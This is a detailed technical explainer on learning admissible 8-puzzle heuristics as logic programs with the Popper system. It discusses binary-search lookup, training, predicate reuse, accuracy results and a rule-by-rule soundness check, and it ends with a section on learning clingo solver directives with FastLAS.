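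The code finds the largest c by binary search. It tests the program in the middle of the table, then continues in the upper half if that program entails the state and in the lower half otherwise, until no programs are left to test. With 22 programs, this takes at most five tests.

The binary search finds the largest c if the costs whose programs entail a state run from 1 upwards without gaps. Correct programs would leave no gaps, because a state with at least nine moves left also has at least eight left. But Popper learns each program separately, so gaps can occur. The start state from the A* example (blank, 4, 2 / 1, 3, 5 / 6, 7, 8) is four moves from the goal. Only the printed programs for costs 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 entail it, so its value by the definition is 9, but the binary search tests costs 11, 5, 2, 3 and 4, in that order, and returns 3.

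The binary search can only lower a value in this way, since it always returns 0 or the cost of some program that entails the state. But it makes the heuristic harder to read, because someone predicting a state's value from the rules also has to know which programs the search will test.

### The training loop

Each round of training adds one program to the table:

1. The code generates states by making moves backwards from the goal.
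2. It runs A* from each state with the current h, for at most 1,000 iterations. If A* finds a path, the cost of that path becomes the state's new value h′. If not, the code drops the state.
3. The target cost c is the smallest new value that is larger than every cost already in the table.
4. States with h′ ≥ c become positive examples, and all others become negative examples.
5. Popper learns a program from these examples, and the code stores it as h[c].

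For instance, when the target is 3, a state with a new value of 7 is a positive example and a state with a new value of 2 is a negative one.

In the first round the table is empty, so h is 0 everywhere and A* searches evenly in all directions. About a thousand arrangements lie within ten moves of a typical state, so with a limit of 1,000 iterations, only states within roughly ten moves of the goal get a value. As the table fills, A* can solve states further away.

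DeepCubeA uses an update that takes less computation, adding the cost of one move to the estimate of the best successor. With Popper, that update could stall. If Popper found no program for cost 5, no state could have a value above 4, so the one-step update would never return more than 1 + 4 = 5. No state would then become a positive example for cost 6 or more, and the table would stop growing. A* measures whole paths, so it can still return 6 or 7 after a failure at 5. A neural network does not have this problem, because even a poor fit produces estimates that later updates can use.

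The A* values are exact while h is admissible. Once h overestimates, A* may return a path that is longer than necessary, and the state may become a positive example for a value that is too high, though never for one that is too low. Dropping the unsolved states also leaves fewer examples where the puzzle is hardest. Panta and colleagues suggest that later versions could use the states A* has expanded to compute a lower bound for an unsolved state.

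### How Popper learns from failed programs

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, whose idea of falsification inspired it. The system repeatedly generates a candidate program, tests it on the examples, and, if the candidate fails, works out which other candidates must fail too.

An answer-set solver generates the candidate programs. Each answer set encodes one candidate, with an atom for every literal in every rule. Prolog then runs the candidate on the examples. If the candidate fails, Popper adds constraints that eliminate the answer sets of related programs that are also certain to fail, just as the constraint `:- move(right).` eliminated one of the two answer sets in the earlier example.

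Cropper and Morel illustrate the procedure with the task of learning a program that finds the last element of a list, and they assume there are only eight candidate programs. The positive examples are the words "laura" and "penelope", each paired with its last letter. One negative example is "emma" paired with the letter m.

- Popper first tries the rule that takes the first element. It fits neither positive example, so it is too specific. Adding conditions to a rule can only make it apply less often, so Popper discards the two candidates that do this.
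- Then it tries the rule that takes the second element. This happens to fit both positive examples, but it also gives m for "emma", so it is too general. Adding rules to a program can only make it entail more, so Popper discards the two candidates that contain this rule and another one.
- The rule that reverses the list and takes the first element fits all the examples, and Popper returns it.

Only three of the eight candidates had to be tested. For a heuristic, a program for cost c is too general if it entails a sampled state with fewer than c moves left, and too specific if it does not entail a sampled state with c or more moves left.

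Popper compares the generality of programs by their syntax. A rule C subsumes a rule D if some substitution for C's variables turns its literals into a subset of D's literals. C then entails everything that D entails. A program P is a generalisation of a program Q, and Q a specialisation of P, if every rule in Q is subsumed by a rule in P. Cropper and Morel prove that discarding generalisations of programs that are too general, and specialisations of programs that are too specific, never removes a solution.

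If a candidate entails no positive example, Popper can also discard every non-recursive program that contains its rules, because those rules contribute nothing to a larger program unless other rules refer to them. This may remove solutions, but never a smallest one, because dropping the useless rules would leave a smaller solution.

The search tries programs in order of size, measured in literals, so the first solution it finds is a smallest one. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) points out that a short failed program rules out more candidates than a long one, which is another advantage of starting small.

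A smallest program is easier to read, but Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, found that minimising size does not always reduce the error on unseen examples. The two rules for cost 2 above seem to illustrate this. They check tiles 1 and 4 because that was a very short way to separate the sampled states, although these tiles are not special in the puzzle in general.

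The original Popper had to fit every example, so a single mislabelled state could force a longer program or make the task unsolvable. It also searched for whole programs, which works for a handful of rules but could hardly have produced the hundreds of rules learned in some of the 8-puzzle runs. *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) describes newer versions that can learn from noisy data and have an extra stage that joins small programs, each of which entails some positive examples and no negative ones. Panta and colleagues presumably used a version with this stage, but they still required a perfect fit and left noisy data to future work.

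Cropper and colleagues also greatly reduced the time wasted on duplicate rules. Two rules that differ only in their variable names mean the same thing, but a solver may generate and test both. Deciding whether two rules are duplicates is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, so the paper uses a condition on the order of the variables that is easier to check. This condition removes many duplicates and always keeps at least one copy of each rule. In some tests, it cut Popper's solving time from more than an hour to 17 seconds. The time limits that shaped many of the 8-puzzle results might therefore matter less today.

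### What the background file decides in advance

Popper can only combine predicates it is given. Panta and colleagues defined 43 for the 8-puzzle. Some identify the tiles, the blank and the nine cells, or specify which cells are adjacent, which tile is on which cell, each tile's goal cell and the next tile in numerical order. Others hold when a tile is in place, when it is out of place, or when a particular row or column is complete.

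Popper was given more than the rules of the puzzle. A person had already decided that being in place or completing a row might matter, whereas DeepCubeA received little beyond the moves and the goal. Much of the learned rules' readability comes from these choices. For example, "Tile 4 is out of place" makes immediate sense because a person defined "out of place". However, only two of the 74 printed rules use a complete row or column.

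The file's omissions matter at least as much as its contents. It provides no way to add or count, so Popper could not write the Manhattan distance, one of the best-known heuristics for this puzzle, as a short program. It can only approximate such a sum by listing arrangements. The file also does not describe moves, so a learned rule can refer to where tiles are but not to what one move would change, and it does not explain why a given arrangement should need so many moves.

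The file also fixes the goal and gives every tile and cell its own predicate, so Popper learned a heuristic for one instance, this puzzle with this goal, rather than for a domain. It is unclear what rules such as the two for cost 2 would mean on a 4 × 4 board.

### Reusing learned rules

A state that needs at least six moves also needs at least five, so the rules for 5 are a natural starting point for 6. Panta and colleagues exploit this with a technique they call predicate reuse. After the code learns h[c], it gives each rule in h[c] its own name and adds the rule to the background knowledge, so that rules for the next cost can use it as a condition.

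In the printed program, 12 of the 74 rules use an earlier one. Eight of these simply repeat a rule from the previous cost, and four add conditions or combine rules. One chain runs from cost 4 to cost 7:

```
c4_rule1(S) :- tile6(T), not_in_place(S, T).
c5_rule1(S) :- tile1(T), not_in_place(S, T), c4_rule1(S).
c6_rule1(S) :- c5_rule1(S).
c7_rule1(S) :- c6_rule1(S).
```

The last rule means that tiles 1 and 6 are both out of place, but a reader has to follow three references to find that out. These references make each rule shorter but harder to understand on its own.

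Reuse also enlarges the search. A rule body is a set of conditions, so if N conditions are available, Popper can form

N(N − 1)(N − 2)(N − 3)(N − 4)(N − 5) / 720

bodies with exactly six of them, which is the longest body in the printed program. For large N this grows with the sixth power of N, so doubling the number of conditions multiplies the number of bodies by about 64.

*Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs* (Cropper, 2019) studies this problem in Metagol, another ILP system, which builds rules from templates. If a learner keeps only a fraction r of its predicates, the number of possible programs with n rules of up to j conditions is multiplied by r^((j+1)n). Keeping half the predicates leaves 1 in 512 programs when n = 3 and j = 2. In experiments with more than 10,000 learning tasks, a version that forgot some of what it had learned did better than one that kept everything.

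The 8-puzzle method also forgets rules, though crudely, by passing on only those learned for the previous cost. This was not enough when Panta and colleagues trained on all 181,440 states. With reuse and a one-hour time limit, Popper learned about 6,000 rules and got no further than cost 21. That is an average of nearly 290 rules per cost, and each rule became a new predicate for the next cost, alongside the 43 predicates in the original file.

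### How accurate the programs are

The main experiments used samples of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 states. The results table lists these sizes as "states per cost-to-go", so each program apparently had a sample of that size. Panta and colleagues trained five times at each size with reuse and five times without, and gave Popper 20 minutes per program. They compared the learned values with the true costs of 942 test states between 1 and 31 moves from the goal.

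They report the mean squared error and R², which is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true costs).

A perfect heuristic scores 1, and one that returns the average cost for every state scores 0. A negative score means the heuristic is less accurate than that constant guess. The published figures imply that the costs of the test states have a variance of about 59.5.

More states generally helped. The best median R² was 0.69, with samples of 2,000, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.3 moves. With reuse, the median rose at every step in sample size. Without reuse, it fell again beyond 1,000. In one version of the paper, Panta and colleagues suggest that larger samples contain more negative examples, so that 20 minutes may no longer be enough to find rules that avoid them all. Larger samples also extended the range of costs that the programs got right at least some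 of the time:

| Sampled states | Highest cost predicted correctly, with reuse | Without reuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 16 | 15 |
| 100 | 18 | 18 |
| 500 | 26 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 22 |
| 2,000 | 26 | 21 |

The most accurate programs are hard to read. A table learned from 500 or more states has roughly 1,100 new rules, whereas the 74 rules that the paper prints come from samples of 100 states.

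Accuracy fell when training used all 181,440 states with their true costs, although this should have been the easiest case because no label is wrong. With half an hour for Popper and no reuse, R² was −1.27, a typical error of 11.6 moves. It was −0.42 with eight hours and reached only 0.36 with 120 hours. The one-hour run with reuse scored −0.004, almost the same as the constant guess. The explanation is probably the same. A program that must avoid every negative example in the whole puzzle is hard to find, and where Popper finds too little, the heuristic returns a value that is too low.

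### How well they guide a search

The second test ran A* on 50 states, with a limit of 10,000 iterations and 1,000 seconds per state. The table gives averages over the states that A* solved, and the last column is the share of those states for which A* found a shortest path.

| Training states | Popper's time limit | Reuse | Expansions | Expansions per second | Seconds | Solved | Shortest path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
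| 1,000 sampled | 20 min | no | 250 | 5.30 | 53 | 100% | 62.4% |
| 1,000 sampled | 20 min | yes | 167 | 2.65 | 86 | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| 2,000 sampled | 20 min | no | 234 | 3.74 | 70 | 100% | 80.8% |
| 2,000 sampled | 20 min | yes | 136 | 1.57 | 118 | 98.4% | 78.4% |
| all | 30 min | no | 1,357 | 11.65 | 118 | 98% | 100% |
| all | 2 hours | no | 560 | 6.00 | 98 | 98% | 100% |
| all | 8 hours | no | 348 | 3.89 | 91 | 98% | 100% |
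| all | 120 hours | no | 112 | 1.33 | 90 | 100% | 100% |
| all | 1 hour | yes | 118 | 1.02 | 156 | 90% | 100% |

Panta and colleagues presented the work at the IJCLR conference on 12 September 2025, and a planning workshop also accepted it. The two versions of the paper have the same averages, and only some standard deviations differ slightly.

The heuristics trained on all states have poor R² scores, yet every path A* found with them was a shortest one. The heuristics trained on samples are closer to the true costs on average, but about a fifth to two-fifths of their paths were too long. This is because a program that rejects every negative example among all 181,440 states cannot overestimate, while one learned from a sample can overestimate or underestimate. R² penalizes both kinds of error equally, so it is a poor guide to whether A* will return shortest paths.

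The overlong paths were only slightly too long, at least with 2,000 sampled states. The 120-hour heuristic solved all 50 states with shortest paths, which averaged 17.92 moves. Without reuse, the paths from the 2,000-state heuristics averaged 18.38 moves, or 0.46 more. Since 19.2% of these paths were not shortest, the overlong ones were an average of 2.4 moves too long. An overlong path in this puzzle is at least two moves too long, so most of them must have been exactly two moves too long.

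### Fewer expansions at a higher price

The rows for all states without reuse show that the better program takes longer per expansion. The 120-hour heuristic needed 112 expansions on average, while the 30-minute heuristic needed 1,357, about twelve times as many. But the 120-hour heuristic managed only 1.33 expansions per second, compared with 11.65 for the 30-minute one, so the average search time fell by only about a quarter, from 118 to 90 seconds.

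The comparison is slightly unfair to the 120-hour heuristic because each average covers only solved states. The 30-minute heuristic failed on one state, and the average path lengths imply that this state was 27 moves from the goal. Even if the 120-hour heuristic spent its full 1,000 seconds on that state, it averaged 72 seconds on the other 49. The saving would then be about 39%, still far from a factor of twelve.

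Most of the gain came early. Between the 8-hour and the 120-hour heuristic, expansions fell by two-thirds, but the time hardly changed.

Predicate reuse worsened the trade-off between expansions and time. With 2,000 sampled states, it cut expansions by 42% but increased the time by 69%, and slightly fewer states were solved. Panta and colleagues suggest that the heuristic becomes slower when its rules refer to earlier rules, so some searches run out of time. Among the heuristics trained on all states, the one with reuse left five of the 50 states unsolved, and those five averaged about 24 moves.

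Expanding an 8-puzzle state produces two to four successors, so the 120-hour heuristic apparently took a few tenths of a second to evaluate each state. The paper gives no results for a neural network or the Manhattan distance on the same 50 states, but it notes that searches with neural heuristics often expand several orders of magnitude more states per second because they use graphics processors.

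The paper suggests evaluating the rules in parallel as a way to catch up in speed. An abstract by Lun Ai in IJCLR's *Accepted Papers* reports speed-ups of one to four orders of magnitude from evaluating logic programs as Boolean matrices on graphics processors. But those programs answer recursive queries about large graphs, such as whether one node can be reached from another. The 8-puzzle rules match many short patterns against one small board, so it is uncertain how much of that gain would carry over.

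## Checking a learned logic program rule by rule

Panta and colleagues don't report checking their 74 printed rules against the puzzle. The hand check below is not theirs, and anyone with those rules and the background file can repeat it.

### A counterexample two moves from the goal

Start at the goal and move the blank down twice. Tiles 3 and 6 each shift up one cell, which gives the state 3, 1, 2 / 6, 4, 5 / blank, 7, 8. Its true cost-to-go is exactly 2, because two moves undo the change and two misplaced tiles need at least two moves. Three rules for higher costs fire anyway. With shorter names, they are:

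```
c4_rule1(S)  :- tile6(T), not_in_place(S, T).

c5_rule3(S)  :- tile(T), after_tile(T, U), not_in_place(S, T),
                indx8(I), onrow(S, U, I).

c12_rule4(S) :- indx4(J), tile(T), indx7(I), onrow(S, T, I),
                goal_index(T, G), is_distinct(G, J).
```

The rule for cost 4 fires whenever tile 6 is out of place. The rule for cost 5 requires a tile on cell 8 whose predecessor is out of place. Here tile 7 is on cell 8 and tile 6 is out of place. The rule for cost 12 requires a tile on cell 7, the bottom-left corner, whose goal cell is in the top row. No numbered tile meets this condition, but the blank does, because the background file declares it as a tile and it is on cell 7 with its goal in the top-left corner.

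The program for cost 1 also entails this state, and no other program does. The stated definition sets h to the largest cost whose program entails the state, which is 12. The binary search tests the programs for costs 11, 5, 8 and 6. Of these, only the one for cost 5 entails the state, so the search returns 5. The heuristic is therefore inadmissible whether h is computed by the definition or by the binary search.

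A* would still find the two-move solution from here. It expands the start state whatever its value, and the next state on the way to the goal has the correct value of 1.

### Ten states that refute 21 programs

The program for cost c is sound if it entails no state with fewer than c moves left. A single state can show that a program is unsound, and states near the goal are the easiest to try because their true costs are easy to establish. The table lists ten of them. U, D, L and R are moves of the blank, starting from the goal. In every row the Manhattan distance equals the number of moves, so that number is the true cost.

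| Moves from the goal | State | True cost | Programs that entail it | Value by definition | Value by binary search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | blank, 1, 2 / 3, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 10, 12 | 12 | 0 |
| R | 1, blank, 2 / 3, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| RR | 1, 2, blank / 3, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 1–3 | 3 | 3 |
| DD | 3, 1, 2 / 6, 4, 5 / blank, 7, 8 | 2 | 1, 4, 5, 12 | 12 | 5 |
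| DDRU | 3, 1, 2 / 6, blank, 5 / 7, 4, 8 | 4 | 1–5, 15, 16 | 16 | 5 |
| DDRUU | 3, blank, 2 / 6, 1, 5 / 7, 4, 8 | 5 | 1–7, 17 | 17 | 7 |
| DDRUUL | blank, 3, 2 / 6, 1, 5 / 7, 4, 8 | 6 | 1–7, 20 | 20 | 7 |
| DDRUULD | 6, 3, 2 / blank, 1, 5 / 7, 4, 8 | 7 | 1–7, 11 | 11 | 11 |
| DRURDL | 3, 2, 5 / 4, blank, 1 / 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 1–5, 18, 19 | 19 | 5 |
| RRDLDRU | 1, 2, 5 / 3, 7, blank / 6, 8, 4 | 7 | 1–5, 8–10, 13, 14, 21, 22 | 22 | 10 |

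Every program from cost 2 to cost 22 entails at least one state in the table whose true cost is lower. Only the program for cost 1 is sound, because it fires whenever something is out of place, which is true of every state except the goal.

These states were chosen to expose errors, so they don't show how often the heuristic overestimates. The seven states within two moves of the goal are a small sample without that bias. The binary search returns a value that is too high for four of them and correct for the other three.

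Popper could have worked correctly and still produced these errors, because a sample of 100 states can easily miss the few next to the goal. For instance, the program for cost 2 fires when tile 1 is out of place, but a single move from the goal can displace tile 1, and the resulting state has cost 1. That state was presumably not among Popper's negative examples.

An unsound program can also contain sound rules, so each rule needs to be checked separately. The other rule for cost 2 fires when tile 4 is out of place. It is sound because tile 4 belongs in the centre, and the blank needs two moves to get there from its corner. A rule for cost 6 fires when tile 3 is on cell 8. This bound is exactly right, because the quickest way to put tile 3 there takes six moves. The blank moves to the centre, the tile shifts right, the blank goes round below it, and the tile shifts down.

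### Binary search needs nested programs

The program has a different problem at the goal. The rule `row1_comp(S)` for cost 12 fires when the top row is complete, and a rule for cost 10 fires when the left column is complete. Both conditions hold at the goal, so its value is 12 by definition. The binary search, however, tests costs 11, 5, 2 and 1. All four tests fail, so it returns 0, which is correct.

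The search skips the faulty programs only because of their position in the table. It relies on the programs being nested, meaning that h[c] entails every state that h[c + 1] entails. Seven of the ten states above have a gap that breaks this pattern, and the goal breaks it because the program for cost 1 does not entail the goal.

Popper learns the programs separately, so nothing enforces nesting. Even if all rounds used the same states and correct labels, programs that were perfect on those states could disagree on others. Predicate reuse helps a little, because a rule with a rule from h[c] among its conditions can only fire where h[c] fires. However, few of the printed rules have such a condition.

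When there are gaps, the result depends heavily on a few programs. The binary search tests cost 11 for every state, and a yes rules out any lower value. One rule for cost 11 fires when tile 6 is in the top row, which can happen after seven moves, as the DDRUULD row shows. The search returns 11 for that state. An inspector with little time should therefore start with the program in the middle of the table.

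A linear search starts at cost 1 and stops at the first program that does not entail the state. It never returns a higher value than the binary search, which also stops where one program entails the state and the next does not, but not always at the first such place. On the ten states, the linear search overestimates five, by at most 2 moves, while the binary search overestimates eight, by up to 4. But the linear search may need 22 tests instead of five, and its lower values would probably make A* expand more states.

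Another option is to make the programs nested without changing the definition, by counting a state as entailed at cost c if any program for c or more entails it. The binary search would then return the same values as the definition, but nesting doesn't make the programs sound, and the value at the goal would be 12. That value wouldn't lengthen any solution, but A* would expand many states it could otherwise have ignored before taking the goal from the queue.

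### What the predicates mean

The program's predicate names can mislead readers. For example, `is_distinct` holds only if the first cell comes before the second in reading order, because the background file lists each pair in one direction only, from `is_distinct(idx1, idx2)` to `is_distinct(idx8, idx9)`. A reader might take the name to mean that the two cells are simply different. A separate predicate, `distinct_indices`, covers both directions, and `not_in_place` uses that one.

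Five learned rules use `is_distinct` directly, and three more depend on it through reuse. This is the rule about tile 6 from the previous section:

```
c11_rule1(S) :- tile6(T), indx(I), onrow(S, T, I),
                indx4(J), is_distinct(I, J).
```

One rule requires tile 6 to be on a cell before cell 4, which means the top row, although the names in the rule suggest that tile 6 can be anywhere except cell 4. Similarly, a rule for cost 7 fires only when tile 5 is on cell 1 or 2, although it seems to mean only that tile 5 is not on cell 3.

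Correcting the file after training would make the heuristic worse. If `is_distinct` worked in both directions, the rule above would fire at the goal, where tile 6 is on cell 7. The binary search starts at cost 11, so the goal would get a value of at least 11. Learned rules depend on how a predicate behaved during training, so anyone who changes the predicate has to learn the rules again.

Other names are misleading too. `onrow` gives a tile's cell, not its row. In one rule for cost 9, the condition `after_tile(T, U)` doesn't restrict U. It only excludes tile 8 and the blank, which have no successor.

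A few conditions have no effect, such as `tile(T)` in the rule for cost 3, which is redundant because `after_tile(T, U)` already requires T to be a tile. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) describes a program that finds such implied conditions in the background knowledge and prevents the learner from building rules with them. The program is meant to speed up learning, but shorter rules would also be easier to check. The `tile(T)` condition may be deliberate, since the Logic and Learning Lab's documentation for *Popper* (2021) describes a setting that requires some variables to have a value before Prolog calls a predicate.

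Finally, a reader can look for conditions that repeat across programs. The condition that tile 2 is on cell 8 appears in the programs for costs 12, 13 and 21. One condition can't have three different minimum costs, so at most the largest bound is informative.

### When sound programs make the heuristic admissible

The same analysis gives a positive result. Suppose every program is sound. If a lookup returns c > 0, then h[c] entails the state, so by soundness

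h*(s) ≥ c = h(s).

If the heuristic returns 0, the inequality still holds. The heuristic is therefore admissible whether its value comes from the definition, the binary search or the cautious lookup, because each returns either 0 or a cost whose program entails the state. The programs don't have to be nested. They also don't have to entail every state they should, because a missing rule can only lower the heuristic's value.

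For the definition, the converse is also true. If h[c] entails a state with fewer than c moves left, the largest entailed cost is at least c, which is too high. The converse doesn't hold for the binary search, which correctly returns 0 for the goal even though two unsound programs entail it.

Admissibility is enough for Panta and colleagues' version of A* to return shortest paths, even though the heuristic values can jump between neighbouring states. In the table, one move raises the binary search's value from 7 to 11. With such jumps, A* may first reach a state by a path that is too long, but this version puts the state back in the queue if it later finds a shorter path.

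### What Popper returns when time runs out

With the heuristics trained on all 181,440 states, every path A* found was a shortest path, presumably because a program that entails no negative example in the whole puzzle is sound. But this explanation depends on what Popper returned when it hit the time limit. It must have hit the limit at least sometimes, because programs that fitted every example in the puzzle would be perfect, and the best run had an R² of only 0.36.

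Popper combines small programs that entail no negative examples. According to Cropper and colleagues, it returns the best hypothesis found so far when it reaches the time limit. An earlier paper, *Learning programs by combining programs* (Cropper, 2022), describes the solver as covering as many positive examples as possible, so Popper can also return a combined program that misses some of them.

Either way, the time limit should not introduce overestimates. A union of sound programs is sound as long as their rules work independently. Cropper gives an example where they don't: a recursive rule that says a person is happy if they are married to someone happy. Combined with another rule for happiness, it can produce conclusions that neither rule produces alone. None of the 74 printed rules is recursive, so a union entails only what its parts entail. If Popper returns nothing, the cost has no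 program, which can lower h but not raise it.

Popper also has a mode for noisy data, in which it may accept some negative examples. The documentation lists it as off by default, and the default time limit of 1,200 seconds matches the 20 minutes used in the main experiments. Given the R² scores, the full-data programs can't all have achieved the perfect fit that Panta and colleagues describe, but the requirement about negative examples seems to have held.

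When Popper learns from samples, neither condition for soundness is guaranteed. Popper receives only some of the low-cost states, and A* may label some of those with too high a cost. A* found shortest paths more often with samples of 2,000 states than with samples of 1,000. This fits the explanation, since a larger sample contains more states that can show a rule is unsound.

The heuristic's admissibility remains an inference, because the search tests used only 50 states and A* can return shortest paths even with an inadmissible heuristic. A direct test would be simple, since Panta and colleagues already have the true cost of every state. It would run each full-data program on all the states below its cost and count how many it entails, which should be zero if the heuristic is admissible.

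### Repairing a rule

The obvious repair for an unsound rule is to delete it. This is safe because, as in Cropper and Morel's pruning method, a program with fewer rules can't entail anything new. Deletion also can't raise a value found by the binary search, because the first test whose answer changes goes from yes to no, which sends the search to lower costs. If the rules used negation, deleting one could make another fire, but the printed rules contain no negation.

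Deletion discards useful information, though. It's wrong that a misplaced tile 6 means at least four moves, but it does mean at least two. A better repair keeps the rule and lowers its bound to the smallest true cost at which it fires:

m(r) = min { h*(s) : rule r fires in s }.

In a state s, the repaired heuristic is the largest m(r) among the rules that fire, or 0 if none fires. It is admissible because each of these values is the minimum of h* over a set of states that includes s, so none can exceed h*(s). It is also the best possible repair of this kind, since any higher bound for a rule would exceed h* in some state where the rule fires.

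For simple rules, m(r) can be worked out from the blank's shortest route:

| Condition | Bound in the printed program | Correct bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tile 4 is out of place | 2 | 2 |
| Tile 6 is out of place | 4 | 2 |
| Tiles 1 and 6 are out of place | 7 | 4 |
| Tile 8 is out of place | 8 | 4 |
| Tile 6 is in the top row | 11 | 7 |
| The top row is complete | 12 | 0 |

For example, the correct bound for tile 8 is 4, because the blank has to cross the board from corner to corner before that tile can move. The last rule becomes useless, since a state with a complete top row may be the goal.

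Repairing a rule to handle a single counterexample may not make it correct. The rule for cost 12 treated the blank as a tile, and restricting it to numbered tiles removes the first counterexample. But the moves DRULDRDLU from the goal lead to 4, 3, 2 / blank, 7, 5 / 1, 6, 8, in which tile 1 is on cell 7. The repaired rule still fires there, with a bound of 12, although the state is only nine moves from the goal.

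### A procedure for other programs

The same steps apply to any heuristic that assigns a program or rule to each cost:

1. Read the background file before the rules. Write down what each predicate does, including for special objects such as the blank, and replace references to earlier rules with the conditions they stand for.
2. Look for counterexamples. Start with the goal and work outwards, testing at each distance d the programs for costs above d.
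3. Record every program that entails each test state, not just the value that the lookup returns. Gaps in the list show that the programs are not nested.
4. Repair the rules, by lowering their bounds if the correct ones are known and by deleting them otherwise.
5. Test the whole heuristic again, on new states as well as the old counterexamples, and measure how many states A* now expands.

The last measurement matters because a heuristic can become admissible but useless. For example, a program with every rule deleted would pass all the other checks.

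If a puzzle has too many states to list, a solver could do the second step. An answer-set program would choose up to c − 1 moves backwards from the goal, and a constraint would eliminate every answer set in which the rule does not fire. Any remaining answer set is a counterexample, and if none remains, the rule is sound for cost c. This is practical only if c is small enough for the solver to cover all the move sequences.

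Some parts of the procedure scale better than others to the heuristics with about 1,100 rules, which are also the more accurate ones. Software can do the testing. At the search speeds that Panta and colleagues report for samples of 2,000 states, testing every logic program on all 181,440 states would take roughly a day and produce a complete list of overestimates. It would also give m(r) for every rule if the software recorded which rules fired.

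Reading the rules is the slowest part of the check. At two minutes per rule, 1,100 rules take more than 36 hours, and the reader must still work out how they interact. Someone who read only the background file and delegated everything else could end up with a heuristic that is provably admissible but that nobody understands, much like a neural network certified against a table of true costs. Rules still have the advantage that each error can be traced to a particular rule. An inspector can lower that rule's bound without changing the other 1,099 rules, which a network's shared weights don't allow.

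## Learning answer-set rules that guide a solver or an agent

The 8-puzzle programs return an estimated cost, but answer-set rules can also guide a search without one. Heuristic directives set which atoms an ASP solver decides first and which truth value it tries. Policy rules recommend actions to an agent. Goal specifications define the target states for a neural heuristic's distance estimates. None of these rules produces a number to compare with h*, so an inspector cannot test them for admissibility and has to consider what harm a wrong rule can do.

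### How a directive steers a solver

An ASP solver repeatedly derives everything that follows from the atoms decided so far, then picks an undecided atom and guesses whether it is true. If the guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver records a constraint that excludes the cause and jumps back to an earlier guess. Solvers commonly prefer to pick atoms involved in recent conflicts, as Duca describes in *Learning ASP Domain-specific Heuristics using Transformers*. This works for any program, but large industrial problems often need more specific guidance.

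In the solver clingo, a person can supply that guidance as a directive:

```
#heuristic cabinetTOthing(C,T) : cabinetDomain(C), thing(T). [1,true]
```

The atom before the colon, here "thing T goes into cabinet C", is the one to decide. The condition after the colon limits when the directive applies. The brackets hold a weight and a modifier. With `true`, the solver decides the atom early and tries making it true, taking atoms with higher weights first. The modifier `false` works the same way, except that the solver tries making the atom false. The modifier `level` affects only the order, and `sign` only the truth value. With `factor`, the solver multiplies its own score for the atom by the weight, and with `init` it changes the atom's initial score.

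Because a directive changes the order of the solver's guesses but not the rules or constraints, a bad one can't make the solver accept a wrong answer. It can slow the search, though, and under a time limit the solver may then return a worse solution or none.

### From four solved instances to thirteen directives

People usually write directives by hand. In *Inductive Learning of Declarative Domain-Specific Heuristics for ASP*, Comploi-Taupe (2023) learned them for the House Reconfiguration Problem, an abstract version of industrial tasks such as arranging modules in racks. Each thing belongs to a person and goes into a cabinet, and each cabinet goes into a room. A cabinet holds at most five things. A room has four cabinet slots and may contain only one person's things. Long things need a high cabinet, which takes up two slots instead of one. Some instances start from an earlier arrangement,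 and the solver searches for the change with the lowest penalty.

The method has four steps:

1. Clingo solves the smallest instance of each of the four types in the benchmark.
2. Each solution becomes a positive example. It lists atoms that have to be true, but none that have to be false.
3. FastLAS learns rules that cover the examples. It is a relative of ILASP that copes with larger rule spaces but requires a type for every variable. Here it took about three minutes.
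4. Each rule becomes a directive, with the rule's head as the atom and its body as the condition.

The method still depended on human expertise, because clingo used human-made directives to find the near-optimal solutions in step 1.

FastLAS returned thirteen rules, including these, with clearer variable names:

```
cabinet(C)                 :- cabinetDomain(C).
cabinetHigh(C)             :- cabinetDomain(C).
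cabinetSmall(C)            :- cabinetDomain(C).
cabinetTOthing(C,T)        :- cabinetDomain(C), thing(T).
reuse_cabinetTOthing(C,T)  :- legacyConfig_cabinetTOthing(C,T).
delete_cabinetTOthing(C,T) :- legacyConfig_cabinetTOthing(C,T).
```

These rules are easy to read but contain little advice. They favour both "high" and "small" for every cabinet, although a cabinet can only be one of the two. They also favour both reusing and deleting every earlier placement. The rule for `cabinetTOthing` favours putting every thing into every cabinet. This rule is the problem's choice rule without the braces that make the choice optional.

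This is probably because the examples exclude no atoms and the background knowledge contains only type definitions, not the constraint that a cabinet is either high or small. A program that derives both high and small for every cabinet therefore covers any example that includes either. A more selective rule would need extra conditions without covering any more examples.

### What the directives did for the solver

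Comploi-Taupe tested two versions. The hard version uses `[1,true]`, so the solver has to try these atoms first. The soft version uses `[2,factor]`, which only doubles their scores. Clingo had ten minutes for each of 94 instances with up to 800 things. It solved 30 of them in at least one configuration and the other 64 in none. The table shows the cost of the best solution found for six of the 30, where lower is better:

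| Instance | No directives | Learned, hard | Learned, soft | Human-made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier arrangement, 8 | 350 | 1,220 | 275 | 275 |
| No earlier arrangement, 9 | 385 | 1,250 | 505 | 300 |
| Long things, 6 | 2,382 | none found | 2,357 | 352 |
| New rooms, 4 | 1,023 | none found | 1,739 | 352 |
| Swap, 2 | 209 | 207 | 8 | 4 |
| Swap, 6 | 2,313 | 1,272 | 2,124 | 4 |

With soft directives, the solver found a better solution than with no directives in 20 of the 30 instances and a worse one in 6. Most of the gains were small, with 13 of the 20 below 10%. With the human-made directives, the solver found a solution for all 30. The soft directives did equally well on nine instances, eight of which had no earlier arrangement, and did worse on the rest, often by a wide margin.

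Hard directives made the result worse in 19 instances, including five where clingo found a solution only without them, and better in nine. The contradictory pairs may be partly responsible. All directives have the same weight, so they don't determine whether the solver tries "high" or "small" first. The results only partly support this explanation. Hard directives also did worse on all 11 instances without an earlier arrangement, where there is nothing to reuse or delete, so the contradiction between reusing and deleting can't be the reason. Opening every available cabinet and room could be just as harmful. On the swap instances, hard directives helped in five of six cases despite the contradictions. A test without the contradictory rules would show how much they matter.

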